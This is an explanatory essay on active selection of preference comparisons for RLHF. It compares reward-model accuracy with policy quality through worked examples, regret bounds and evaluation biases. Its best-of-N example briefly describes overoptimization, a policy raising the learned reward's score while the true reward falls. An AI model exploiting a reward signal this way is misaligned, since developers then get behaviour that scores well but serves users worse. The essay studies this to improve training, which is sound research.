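# Reward-model accuracy and policy quality as measures of active preference selection

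## How active selection works and how its success is measured

Active selection is a method for choosing which comparisons people judge when developers train an AI system on human preferences. In each comparison, a person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt or, in simulated robotics, the better of two short clips of behaviour. Developers use many of these judgements to fit a reward model, which gives each response or behaviour a numerical score. They then use the scores to train or steer a policy, the language model or agent whose behaviour they want to improve. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

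Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, especially when they require a doctor. Active selection aims to get more out of each one by asking only about comparisons that should teach the model a lot. The baseline is random sampling, which draws comparisons uniformly from the same candidates under the same label budget. Whether active selection beats that baseline depends partly on whether researchers score the reward model or the policy, because the two scores can favour different methods.

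### One comparison, from pool to policy

In a hypothetical example, a company wants its chatbot to answer questions about medicines more clearly. Its current model writes two replies to a question about taking ibuprofen for a cold. Reply a is short and direct, and reply b is long and full of caveats. The pair joins 20,000 others in the pool, the set of comparisons that nobody has labelled yet. The company can pay for 500 labels this week, so it ranks the pairs by a score called an acquisition function, which places the ibuprofen pair in the top 500. A labeller picks reply a. The company then refits its reward model on all the labels it has, uses the new model to rank the remaining pool again, and sends the next 500 pairs for labelling. When the labelling budget runs out, it trains the policy.

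Real loops differ mostly in where the pool and the labels come from. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared, hides the labels, and reveals each label when the acquisition function picks that pair. The labels are real human judgements, but only on old responses. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses on-policy responses, meaning that the latest version of the policy writes new ones at every step. These have no stored labels, so OpenAI's GPT-4 judges them. A model that stands in for people like this is a proxy judge, and most studies in this field rely on one.

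The label reaches the reward model through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the reward model currently scores reply a at 1.2 and reply b at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks a is about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give about 0.73.

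Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model scores a at 1.2 and b at 0.2 and the labeller picks a, the loss is 0.31 and the update moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks b, the loss is 1.31 and the update is much larger and in the opposite direction. A single label is weak evidence, because even if 1.2 and 0.2 were the true rewards, labellers would still pick b 27% of the time.

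### How acquisition functions rank the pool

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, also called entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. Its weakness is that a prediction of 0.5 may mean either that the model has learned nothing about this kind of pair or that people are split on it, and in the second case the model would learn little from more labels.

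Ensemble disagreement methods train several reward models on the same labels and measure how much their predictions differ for each pair. A wide spread means that the labels collected so far don't determine which option is preferred. If every model gives each option a 0.5 probability of being preferred, the spread is zero and the pair moves down the ranking of pairs to label.

Information gain expresses the same idea in terms of entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The rule, usually called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference is how much a label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters.

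For example, if one model predicts 0.9 and another predicts 0.1, their average is 0.5 and the information gain is 0.37 (in natural-log units). If both predict 0.5, the average is still 0.5 but the gain is zero. Uncertainty sampling uses only the average, so it scores both pairs the same.

Labelling happens in batches because retraining after every label is impractical, but the 500 highest-scoring pairs may all be near-copies of each other. Melo and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards prompts unlike those already chosen. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use D-optimality, a criterion from classical statistics that scores the batch as a whole. It favours batches in which the responses differ in different ways from pair to pair and the preferred response is still uncertain. They compare pairs with predictable outcomes to a chess match between a world champion and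 a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to criteria based only on an estimate's uncertainty. Suppose the estimated score difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.3 ± 0.6 for another (invented figures). The first estimate is less certain, but its whole range lies above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second ranges from −0.3 to 0.9, so either response could be the winner. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and queries the pair with the largest result, so it would choose the second pair. That choice seems right if the aim is to predict which response people prefer.

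Muldrew and colleagues do nearly the opposite, choosing pairs with a large predicted gap. They reason that some of those predictions will be confidently wrong, and that training on these mistakes will produce large corrections to the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favours wide gaps, on the hypothesis that a policy learns more from a clear contrast in quality than from two good responses. An acquisition function therefore reflects an assumption about what the labels are for, and a rule designed to sort close calls may not be the best one for improving a policy.

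### Three ways to get a policy from the labels

Best-of-N is the least compute-intensive way to use the reward model, and it involves no further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The output depends directly on the reward model's scores, but only on which response scores highest.

PPO-style training, named after the proximal policy optimization algorithm, changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β multiplied by the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The penalty grows as the policy's output drifts away from the reference model's. It is used partly because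 the reward model is only reliable on responses similar to those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the same objective as PPO-style training and note that its best solution has a known form: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the policy. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

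loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

Here w is the preferred response, l the rejected one, π the policy, π_ref the reference model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of w and halved that of l relative to π_ref implies a preference probability of only about 0.53, so training continues to raise the probability of w relative to that of l.

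A policy trained with DPO is therefore not trained against any reward model that the same study scores separately. In the set-up of Melikidze and colleagues, three models learn from the same labels. A small ensemble picks the response pairs, a freshly trained ordinary reward model is evaluated on a reward-model test, and a language model trained with DPO is evaluated on a set of policy tests. The language model never receives a score from either of the others. If the reward model and the policy both improve, the labels suited both, but it does not follow that the better reward model caused the better policy, as it could under best-of-N or PPO.

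### What each measure captures

Held-out accuracy is how often the reward model picks the preferred option in comparisons it was not trained on. It doesn't measure the model's confidence in each choice, and its maximum is below 100% wherever people disagree. Melo and colleagues put agreement between human labellers at 60 to 75%.

Log-likelihood, unlike accuracy, takes confidence into account. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the label people chose, and higher is better. A model that assigns 0.51 to the chosen label and one that assigns 0.99 are equally accurate on that pair, but their log-likelihoods are −0.67 and −0.01. Always guessing 0.5 gives −0.69, and a confident error that assigns 0.01 to the chosen label gives −4.6. Shen and colleagues use a rank correlation instead. They have the reward model rank 500 responses to each test prompt and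 compare that ranking with one from a stronger reward model, which they treat as ground truth.

Policy quality can be measured by regret, which is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy obtained. If the best policy would earn 5.0 and the trained one earns 4.6, regret is 0.4. Theorists often use a stricter form, the suboptimality gap, which is the largest shortfall on any single prompt. Zhao and Jun object that this gap focuses on the worst prompt and doesn't measure how well a reward model ranks the responses below the best one. For example, a reward model that identifies the best of three responses has a gap of zero even if it cannot tell the second-best from the worst. This second objection hardly matters for best-of-N, but it matters more for PPO-style training, which also uses the scores of mediocre responses.

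Return is the total reward an agent collects over one episode, such as a simulated robot's attempt to walk across a room. Later rewards often count for less. Return is the natural measure in simulated control, where the experimenter wrote the true reward and can add it up.

Language models have no true reward to add up, so researchers mostly use win rate instead, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to an opponent's. A win rate means little unless the judge and the opponent are named. Muldrew and colleagues compare the policy's responses with those of its own starting model on film reviews, but with human-written summaries on Reddit posts, so a win rate of 0.6 on one task is not comparable with 0.6 on the other.

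Best-of-N is also used to test a reward model. The reward model picks one of N responses, and a different judge scores the pick, since it would be circular for the reward model to score its own choice. Zhao and Jun report the result as a relative gain. Suppose a randomly picked response scores 1.0 on average, the baseline's pick 1.5 and their method's pick 1.55 (these figures are also invented). They would call that a 10% improvement, because 0.05 is a tenth of the 0.5 that the baseline gains over a random pick.

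### Two claims under one slogan

The claim that active selection beats random selection can mean that it produces a better reward model per label or a better policy per label. Researchers can test either claim by comparing the methods at a fixed label budget, or by counting how many labels each needs to reach the same level of performance. Melikidze and colleagues complain that most studies look at only one of the two outcomes. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) study only the policy in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, where they train with DPO on fresh on-policy responses.

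| Study | Measure of the reward model | Measure of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Log-likelihood on test comparisons | None |
| Muldrew and colleagues | None | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
| Oh and colleagues | None | Win rate judged by proxy judges; change in benchmark accuracy |
| Shen and colleagues | Rank correlation | Best-of-N, N = 500 |
| Zhao and Jun | Held-out accuracy | Best-of-N, N = 8 |
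| Melikidze and colleagues | RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models | Four benchmarks after DPO |

Three of the six papers report measures of both reward-model accuracy and policy quality, but their evidence on policy quality is not equally strong. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhao and Jun train a policy. For their policy measure, they test the reward model on its top pick instead of on pairs. Only Melikidze and colleagues both score a reward model and train a policy, but they train it with DPO, so they do not test whether the reward model they scored would have produced a good policy.

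### Cheap scores and expensive ones

The time and money needed for evaluation explain much of this pattern. Shen and colleagues can retrain their small reward model on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, so testing it after every batch is practical. Zhao and Jun average their accuracy figures over 50 runs with fresh splits of the data. Muldrew and colleagues instead retrain a policy from its starting weights after each batch, for 50 or 70 passes through the data, and then pay for GPT-4 judgments on 1,024 test prompts. The expense limited how often they could evaluate, and they report results for four label budgets per task.

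Policy training also adds noise unrelated to which comparisons people labelled, through the random seed, the sampled responses and the judge. With 1,024 prompts and a win rate near one half, sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points in a single run, and small gains from active selection can easily be that size. PPO results are known to vary a lot between runs. DPO results vary less, but in some settings Oh and colleagues found a spread between seeds larger than the average change in benchmark accuracy.

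But the policy score is sometimes the more stable measure. After checking how much their results varied, Melikidze and colleagues counted a difference of 0.008 as significant on the policy benchmarks but required 0.02 on RewardBench 2.

If a study finds no gain in the policy, the acquisition function may be useless, or there may have been too few runs to detect its benefit. Researchers who measure the reward model instead can do enough runs, but they have to assume that a better reward model leads to a better policy, which Zhao and Jun list as an open question.

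## Why a more accurate reward model can give a worse policy

A more accurate reward model can lead to a worse policy, even in cases small enough to check by hand. Held-out accuracy weights every comparison equally, but a policy depends mainly on the few responses that the reward model ranks highest. A mistake near the top of the ranking can therefore ruin the policy, while one near the bottom may not affect it.

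### Four responses and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1. Model 1 ranks them B, A, C, D, which gets every pair right except A and B, or five of the six. Model 2 ranks them A, D, C, B, which gets only the three pairs that include A right, no better than random guessing. Yet a policy that always gives the top-ranked response earns a true reward of 3 with Model 1 and 10 with Model 2.

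The size of the difference depends on how hard the policy optimises against the reward model. Under best-of-N, averaged over every possible set of N different responses, the true rewards are:

| Responses to choose from | Model 1 | Model 2 | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.17 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 7.75 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

With two candidates, A and B appear together in only one set out of six, and both models do better than a random pick. With three candidates they appear together in half of the sets, and with four they always do. Model 1 therefore gets worse as the number of candidates grows, and ends up below a random pick. The reward model's own score keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization. An experimenter who tested only best-of-2 would find the two models 0.5 apart and miss most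 of the problem.

The effect of Model 1's mistake depended on which two items it swapped. If it had swapped C and D instead of A and B, it would still have ranked five of the six pairs correctly, but its top pick would have earned 10.

### Which errors reach the policy

A short derivation identifies the errors that matter. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its average reward according to the reward model. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ the policy with the highest learned reward. Adding and subtracting the learned values splits the regret of π̂ into three differences:

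J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle difference cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest learned reward by definition. Dropping it leaves a bound:

regret ≤ |error in the value of π*| + |error in the value of π̂|

Suppose each model in the example assigns the scores 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the responses in the order it ranks them. Model 1 scores B at 10 and A at 3. It undervalues the best response, A, by 7 and overvalues its top-ranked response, B, by 7, so the bound is 14 and the actual regret is 7. Model 2 scores A correctly, and A is both the best response and its top-ranked one, so the bound and the regret are both zero. Model 2 also scores D too high by 2 and B too low by 2, but these errors affect neither the bound nor the regret because neither the optimal policy nor Model 2's policy produces those responses.

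Someone collecting labels still can't ignore the other responses, because nobody knows in advance which one the learned policy will favour. If Model 2 had scored D at 11, its policy would have chosen D and the full error would have entered the bound. Optimisation selects for high scores, so it tends to select responses that the reward model overvalues.

The same derivation works for PPO-style training, because a policy's KL penalty is the same under the true and learned rewards and therefore cancels. But the penalty also keeps the policy spread over many responses, so a reward error on any of them matters in proportion to how often the policy produces that response.

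*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this three-way split and constructs a case in which more labels never fix the policy. Four actions have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so the fourth is the best. These rewards come from two features. One adds −1 to the first and second actions, and the other adds 0.1 to the first and fourth. Of the n labels, n − 1 compare the first action with the second, and one compares the second with the third.

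The n − 1 labels give information only about the value of the minor feature. The estimate for the major feature depends on one label, and a labeller picks the worse action in that comparison about 27% of the time. When that happens, the reward model scores the harmful feature as beneficial, and the policy picks one of the first two actions and loses at least 1 in reward. Expected regret therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

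Meanwhile, the reward model becomes more accurate on comparisons drawn the same way as its training data. Zhu and colleagues prove that its estimation error, weighted by how much the data cover each feature, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If n is large enough, the reward model would order the first two actions correctly and so get all but one in n such comparisons right. The proof assumes that rewards are a linear function of known features, that these features and their weights are bounded, and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

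Their remedy is pessimism, valuing each policy at the lowest reward consistent with the labels. A pessimistic value is very unlikely to exceed the true one, so the third difference in the split can be dropped, leaving only the error on the best policy. That error shrinks with more labels if the data cover the best policy's features. They do here, because the fourth action has only the minor feature, which n − 1 labels measure. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model as a rough form of pessimism. An active learner could also fix the problem by asking for a few more labels on the second and third actions.

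### A perfect ranking can still teach slowly

The regret bound assumes that the policy fully maximises the learned reward, but real training usually stops well short of that. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how quickly the true reward rises during training. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, not by how much. A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly but give almost the same score to all the responses that the current policy is likely to write, with large differences only for responses that the policy almost never writes. PPO-style training then gets a very weak signal from the reward model, so the true reward rises slowly.

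They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses sampled from the policy. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly. It also shows that the true reward can rise quickly under a reward model whose accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, provided that the starting policy gives a reasonable probability to some good response. Model 2 has the same pattern as this second reward model, ranking the best response first and the rest in reverse order. Its accuracy is 3 in 6, which equals 2 divided by the 4 possible responses. With 1,000 possible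 responses, that pattern would have an accuracy of 0.2%.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, tiny training steps and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Small steps are normal in practice, but language models don't meet the other two conditions, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They compressed the scores of the ground-truth reward model without changing their order. Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, which correctly ordered between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses.

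This result is about how quickly the policy improves. With longer training, gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. The problem does not affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. A more accurate model can do worse than a less accurate one there only if it still makes mistakes, as Model 1 does.

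### Zhao and Jun's case for getting every pair right

Zhao and Jun want a reward model that, with high probability, picks the preferred response in every pair in the pool, which is more than a good policy requires. They reason that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses as well as pick a winner, and that any set of responses can be broken down into pairs.

For this goal, the important question about a pair is whether the confidence interval around its estimated score difference excludes zero. Call the true score difference the margin. The reward model picks the right response as long as its error is smaller than the margin, so a pair with a margin of 2 can tolerate an error of 1.9, while a pair with a margin of 0.1 can tolerate almost none. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the labels among the pairs so as to minimise

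the largest value, over all pairs, of (uncertainty of the estimated difference) / |margin|

The classical criterion G-optimality minimises the largest uncertainty and leaves out the division. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of this kind, which always queries the pair with the widest confidence interval.

Zhao and Jun's algorithm works in rounds because the true margins are unknown at the start. It collects some initial labels, estimates the margins, drops every pair whose estimated margin exceeds a threshold, then halves the threshold and plans the next round. At the end, it queries all the pairs from those rounds again and fits the final model to the new labels. It needs new labels because the confidence interval is valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the fit.

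They also prove that no method with the same guarantee could need far fewer labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in their label count is at most about 1.2 times the theoretical minimum if no margin exceeds 2, and at most about 19 times the minimum if margins go up to 5.

Their greedy rule is a simpler version of the same idea. It ranks pairs by the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. They call this figure the "remaining uncertainty", because it is how much the margin of error must shrink before the interval excludes zero. The rule does not select a pair with a negative figure while any other pair has a positive one.

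Theorem 5 in their paper compares this greedy rule with the widest-interval rule on d pairs that share no features. One pair has a small margin ε, and the rest have a margin of 1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows with 1/margin². The widest-interval rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair receives as many as the small-margin pair needs, and the total is of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops querying the large-margin pairs early, so its total is of order d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 labels for the widest-interval rule and 200 for the greedy rule, again without constants and logarithms.

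The same case looks different when measured by regret. Suppose that the 100 pairs belong to 100 prompts with two responses each. An even spread settles the 99 clear pairs after about 100 labels in these units. One near-tie remains, where a wrong choice adds regret of 0.1 on one prompt, or 0.001 on average over all of them. The widest-interval rule needs another 9,900 labels to settle it. The greedy rule needs only 200 labels in total, but half of them still go to the near-tie. Its fifty-fold advantage comes from settling a pair that hardly affects the policy.

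### Is the suboptimality gap really a bad target?

Zhao and Jun's first objection to the suboptimality gap is that it depends only on the worst prompt. They add that earlier work using it proved only worst-case guarantees, which do not reflect how hard a particular problem is.

A construction by Das and colleagues illustrates the first part. All prompts in the pool but one give the reward model the same information, and the prompts to be labelled are chosen at random. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels (figures chosen here for illustration), their formulas give a 90% chance that the sample misses the exceptional prompt and every label favours the better response. In that case the reward model gets 999 prompts right and one wrong, an accuracy of 99.9%. Its average regret is 0.007, but its suboptimality gap is 6.9.

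Das and colleagues conclude that random sampling isn't good enough. That is reasonable if a bad answer to the missed prompt is dangerous, but much less so if all prompts matter equally. The simple solution in that case is to average regret over prompts, as Zhu and colleagues do. Zhao and Jun's goal doesn't avoid the problem, since getting a single near-tie wrong anywhere in the pool counts as failure, however small the resulting regret.

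The complaint about worst-case guarantees is weaker, because measuring regret doesn't rule out guarantees that adapt to the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) prove a bound of order d²/Δ on cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all rounds of learning, using on the order of d²/Δ² labels. Here d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest nonzero gap between the best response to a prompt and any other response, so larger gaps mean fewer labels. Their algorithm draws one response at random, finds the response with the highest optimistic estimate against it, and requests a label only if the comparison is uncertain enough. The theorem sets this uncertainty threshold in proportion to Δ, which users would have to guess in practice.

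Cumulative regret and the suboptimality gap are different measures, so this doesn't refute Zhao and Jun's description of earlier work. But Δ depends only on gaps to the best response. In the four-response example, Δ is 7, while the smallest margin between any two responses is 1. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of these values, so this factor is 49 times larger for ranking every pair correctly than for identifying the best response. A near-tie for first place also increases Ji and colleagues' bound, but a near-tie between two poor responses does not.

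### The price of a near-tie

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer the better of two responses 52.5% of the time when the reward gap between them is 0.1, and 88% of the time when it is 2.

Telling 52.5% from an even split requires a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, which takes about 1,500 labels at the usual 95% confidence level. A majority of that many labels would be right about 97% of the time. For the second pair, a majority of five labels is right about 98.6% of the time.

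The first pair needs far more labels, and choosing correctly there also gains less reward. Guessing at random loses 0.05 on average in the first pair and 1.0 in the second. Labeling recovers almost all of that loss in both pairs, but it takes 1,500 labels in the first and five in the second, so each label on the second, clearer pair yields about 6,000 times as much reward. More generally, halving a small gap quadruples the number of labels needed and halves the reward they can recover, which cuts the return per label by a factor of eight.

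A rule that is close to ideal for accuracy can therefore waste most of a budget if the aim is a good policy. The waste should be smaller when the budget is tight, because most intervals are wide early on and the greedy rule is still settling pairs with real differences. This may partly explain why the greedy rule also did well on best-of-8 selection in Zhao and Jun's experiments. Their round-based algorithm also has a natural place to stop early. They prove that, with high probability, the pairs left in any round have true margins of at most twice that round's threshold, so someone willing to lose 0.2 on a pair could stop at a threshold of 0.1.

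The calculation treats each pair in isolation, but in practice nobody collects 1,500 labels for one pair. A reward model learns about a pair from labels on similar pairs, so labeling a near-tie may be worthwhile for what the model learns about other pairs. Theorem 5 also leaves out this benefit because its pairs share no features.

### When the fine ordering matters

Zhao and Jun's second objection is that the suboptimality gap ignores the ranking of responses below the best one. How much that ranking matters depends on how often the policy produces those responses.

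With a KL penalty, the policy produces all four responses some of the time. Suppose that the reference model writes A, B, C and D equally often, that β is 5, and that the models give the scores listed earlier. The average true reward is 7.01 for the best policy under the true rewards and 6.91 for the best policy under Model 2's scores. Model 2 ranks B, C and D in reverse order, but this lowers the average by only 0.10 because their true rewards differ so little. Model 1's single mistake lowers the average to 3.74, which is below the reference model's average.

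The order matters much more if the policy rarely writes the best response. Suppose the policy writes A only 1% of the time and each of the other three responses 33% of the time. Under best-of-8, A is among the candidates in about 8% of cases. In the other cases, Model 1 nearly always picks B and Model 2 nearly always picks D. The average true reward is about 3.0 with Model 1 and 1.7 with Model 2, so the more accurate model gives the better policy.

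The same applies to a reward model that developers plan to reuse. A policy that never writes A today may write it often after another round of training, and a different language model may write mostly C and D. Labels on comparisons that make no difference to the current policy can become useful later, if the responses differ enough to matter.

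## How the choice of test comparisons changes the result

A reward model's held-out accuracy depends on the evaluation distribution, the distribution from which researchers draw the test comparisons. Changing only the mix of test pairs can reverse the ranking of two methods.

In a hypothetical example, ordinary pairs contain at least one mediocre response and the other pairs contain two strong ones. One reward model learns from randomly sampled labels and another from actively selected ones.

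| Test pairs | Random sampling | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 75% | 80% |
| Strong pairs only | 60% | 55% |
| 90% ordinary, 10% strong | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% ordinary, 50% strong | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 10% ordinary, 90% strong | 61.5% | 57.5% |

Each mixed figure is a weighted average, such as 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 = 73.5. If w is the share of ordinary pairs, random sampling scores 60 + 15w and active selection scores 55 + 25w, so active selection scores higher only when w is above 0.5.

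The right mix of test comparisons depends on what the reward model is for. A developer who wants to filter out poor responses probably cares most about ordinary pairs. But a policy that has already had some training may write mostly strong responses, and a reward model that ranks those badly won't improve the policy much further.

Researchers can report the two accuracies separately and let readers weight them for their own mix of pairs, but then the test set needs enough of the rarer pairs. In a test set of 1,000 pairs with 10% strong ones, the 60% figure comes from 100 pairs and has a standard error of 4.9 points, about as large as the gap between the methods. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,400 strong pairs.

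### What the common test sets estimate

The simplest test set is a random sample of the pool, set aside before selection starts. It estimates accuracy on new pairs like those in the pool, and every method is scored on the same pairs. The result also depends on whether researchers split the pool by pair or by prompt. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, and a split by pair would put some of them in training and the rest in the test. The score would then partly reflect how well the model ranks responses it has already seen.

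A public benchmark such as RewardBench 2 makes results from different papers comparable, but it estimates accuracy only on its own prompts and responses, and that accuracy may not predict policy quality. Razin and colleagues point out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the training prompts and to on-policy responses. They warn that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if these differ much from the benchmark's prompts and responses, so they measure accuracy on the training prompts.

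Test pairs from another source show whether the reward model works beyond the data it was trained on, but a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because several things change at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares the datasets in one such test. HelpSteer3 has considerably longer prompts and preferred responses than Anthropic Helpful, although both concern helpfulness. Among the harmlessness datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF's labels indicate which response is safer, while RAIL's are based on several responsible-AI criteria. A reward model could fail on RAIL because the responses are unfamiliar or because it correctly learned a different labelling rule.

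On-policy pairs estimate a reward model's accuracy on the responses that the policy currently writes, and this can be much lower than its accuracy on other responses. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reproduces figures from earlier work on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from a model of the same size trained on human feedback. For a smaller reward model, agreement fell from 67.5% to 57.4%. Agreement may have fallen partly because the summaries in each pair were closer in quality, and people also agree less with each other on such pairs.

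An on-policy test set goes out of date as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to this drift. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, and the policy moves further from them with every update. The paper shows that the reward model's estimate is inconsistent for the new policy, meaning that unlimited labels on the old responses would not remove the error. It proposes retraining the reward model with more weight on old responses that the new policy is likely to write. The same weights could in principle update an old test set, but they could not make up for responses that the old policy almost never wrote.

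Testing each reward model on-policy, with pairs of responses from its own policy, complicates comparisons between methods because the test pairs differ. It would be fairer to combine responses from all the policies and test every reward model on the same pairs. Policy-aligned queries, a technique from simulated control, apply the on-policy idea to selection rather than testing, by collecting preferences on behaviour close to the current policy's.

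### Why leftover pairs mislead

If an experiment with stored labels uses the pairs left over after selection as its test set, each method is tested on different pairs. The leftover pairs need no new labels, but active selection has usually removed the ones that were hard for that method's reward model.

Take an invented pool of 10,000 pairs, 6,000 easy and 4,000 hard. Every reward model gets 90% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones right, no matter which labels it learned from. Three methods each select 2,000 pairs:

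| Pairs selected | Easy pairs left | Hard pairs left | Accuracy on leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,800 | 3,200 | 78% |
| Only hard pairs | 6,000 | 2,000 | 82.5% |
| Only easy pairs | 4,000 | 4,000 | 75% |

The three reward models are equally good and would all score 78% on a random split. The bias also grows with the budget. After 4,000 labels, the method that selects hard pairs would have only easy pairs left for testing and would score 90%, so its learning curve would rise steeply even though the model had learned nothing extra. The bias lowers the scores of rules that favour wide predicted gaps, such as the one used by Muldrew and colleagues, because they tend to remove easy pairs from the test set.

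Testing on the selected pairs instead, for example by cross-validation, can reverse the error. In this example, the method that selects hard pairs would score 60%. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes a controlled version, with 30 labelled points placed at chosen distances from the boundary between two classes. Cross-validation overestimated or underestimated performance depending on where the points lay.

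The easy solution is to set the test pairs aside before the first query. When labels are too scarce for that, researchers can correct the average with weights. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives weights that remove the bias from actively selected data. These weights work only if every pair had some chance of being selected, so they can't correct for a rule that always takes the 500 highest-scoring pairs. The paper also finds that the bias can help when training neural networks, although it can hurt simpler models such as linear regression.

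*Active Testing* (2021) argues that selection bias does far more harm in testing than in training. But with suitable weights, its method for choosing test points estimates the loss more precisely than uniform sampling does with the same number of labels.

### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Even a reward model that matches the true rewards exactly can't predict every label. Suppose half the comparisons in a test set have a reward gap of 2, where labellers pick the better response 88% of the time, and the other half have a gap of 0.1, where they pick it 52.5% of the time. The highest expected accuracy is then about 70%.

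Noise also shrinks the measured difference between methods. Let a be the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the truly better response, and q the chance that a labeller does. If the two make their errors independently, expected accuracy is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

One method's measured lead over another equals its lead in accuracy at finding the truly better response, multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the test label favors that response. This factor is 0.76 when the two responses' true rewards differ by 2 and 0.05 when they differ by 0.1. A 20-point lead in accuracy is therefore measured as 15 points on pairs with the larger gap and 1 point on pairs with the smaller gap.

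This is awkward for Zhao and Jun, whose rules spend labels on near-ties. A test with noisy human labels would hardly register the benefit.

When labellers are simulated, the experimenter sets the ceiling on accuracy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔr), where Δr is the reward gap and β controls the labeller's reliability. Raising β from its default of 1 to 10 would lift the ceiling on pairs with a gap of 0.1 from 52.5% to 73% without any change to the reward models, so accuracies from simulations with different noise settings aren't comparable.

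People sometimes disagree about a pair because they have strong and opposite preferences, not because they are indifferent. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that reward models predict similar reward gaps for disputed pairs and for pairs where annotators agree, even after training on every annotator's label. If people split evenly on a pair, no model's expected accuracy on it can exceed 50%, but confident models will have a worse log-likelihood.

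### How the measures disagree

Accuracy and log-likelihood can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model predicts the label correctly on 80% of test pairs and always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, while a second is correct on 70% and always gives its choice 0.7. The first is more accurate, but its average log-likelihood is −0.93, which is worse than the second model's −0.61 and even the −0.69 from assigning 0.5 to every pair. Melo and colleagues report log-likelihood for their method, BAL-PM, so their result depends on how well the model's confidence is calibrated as well as how often its choices are correct.

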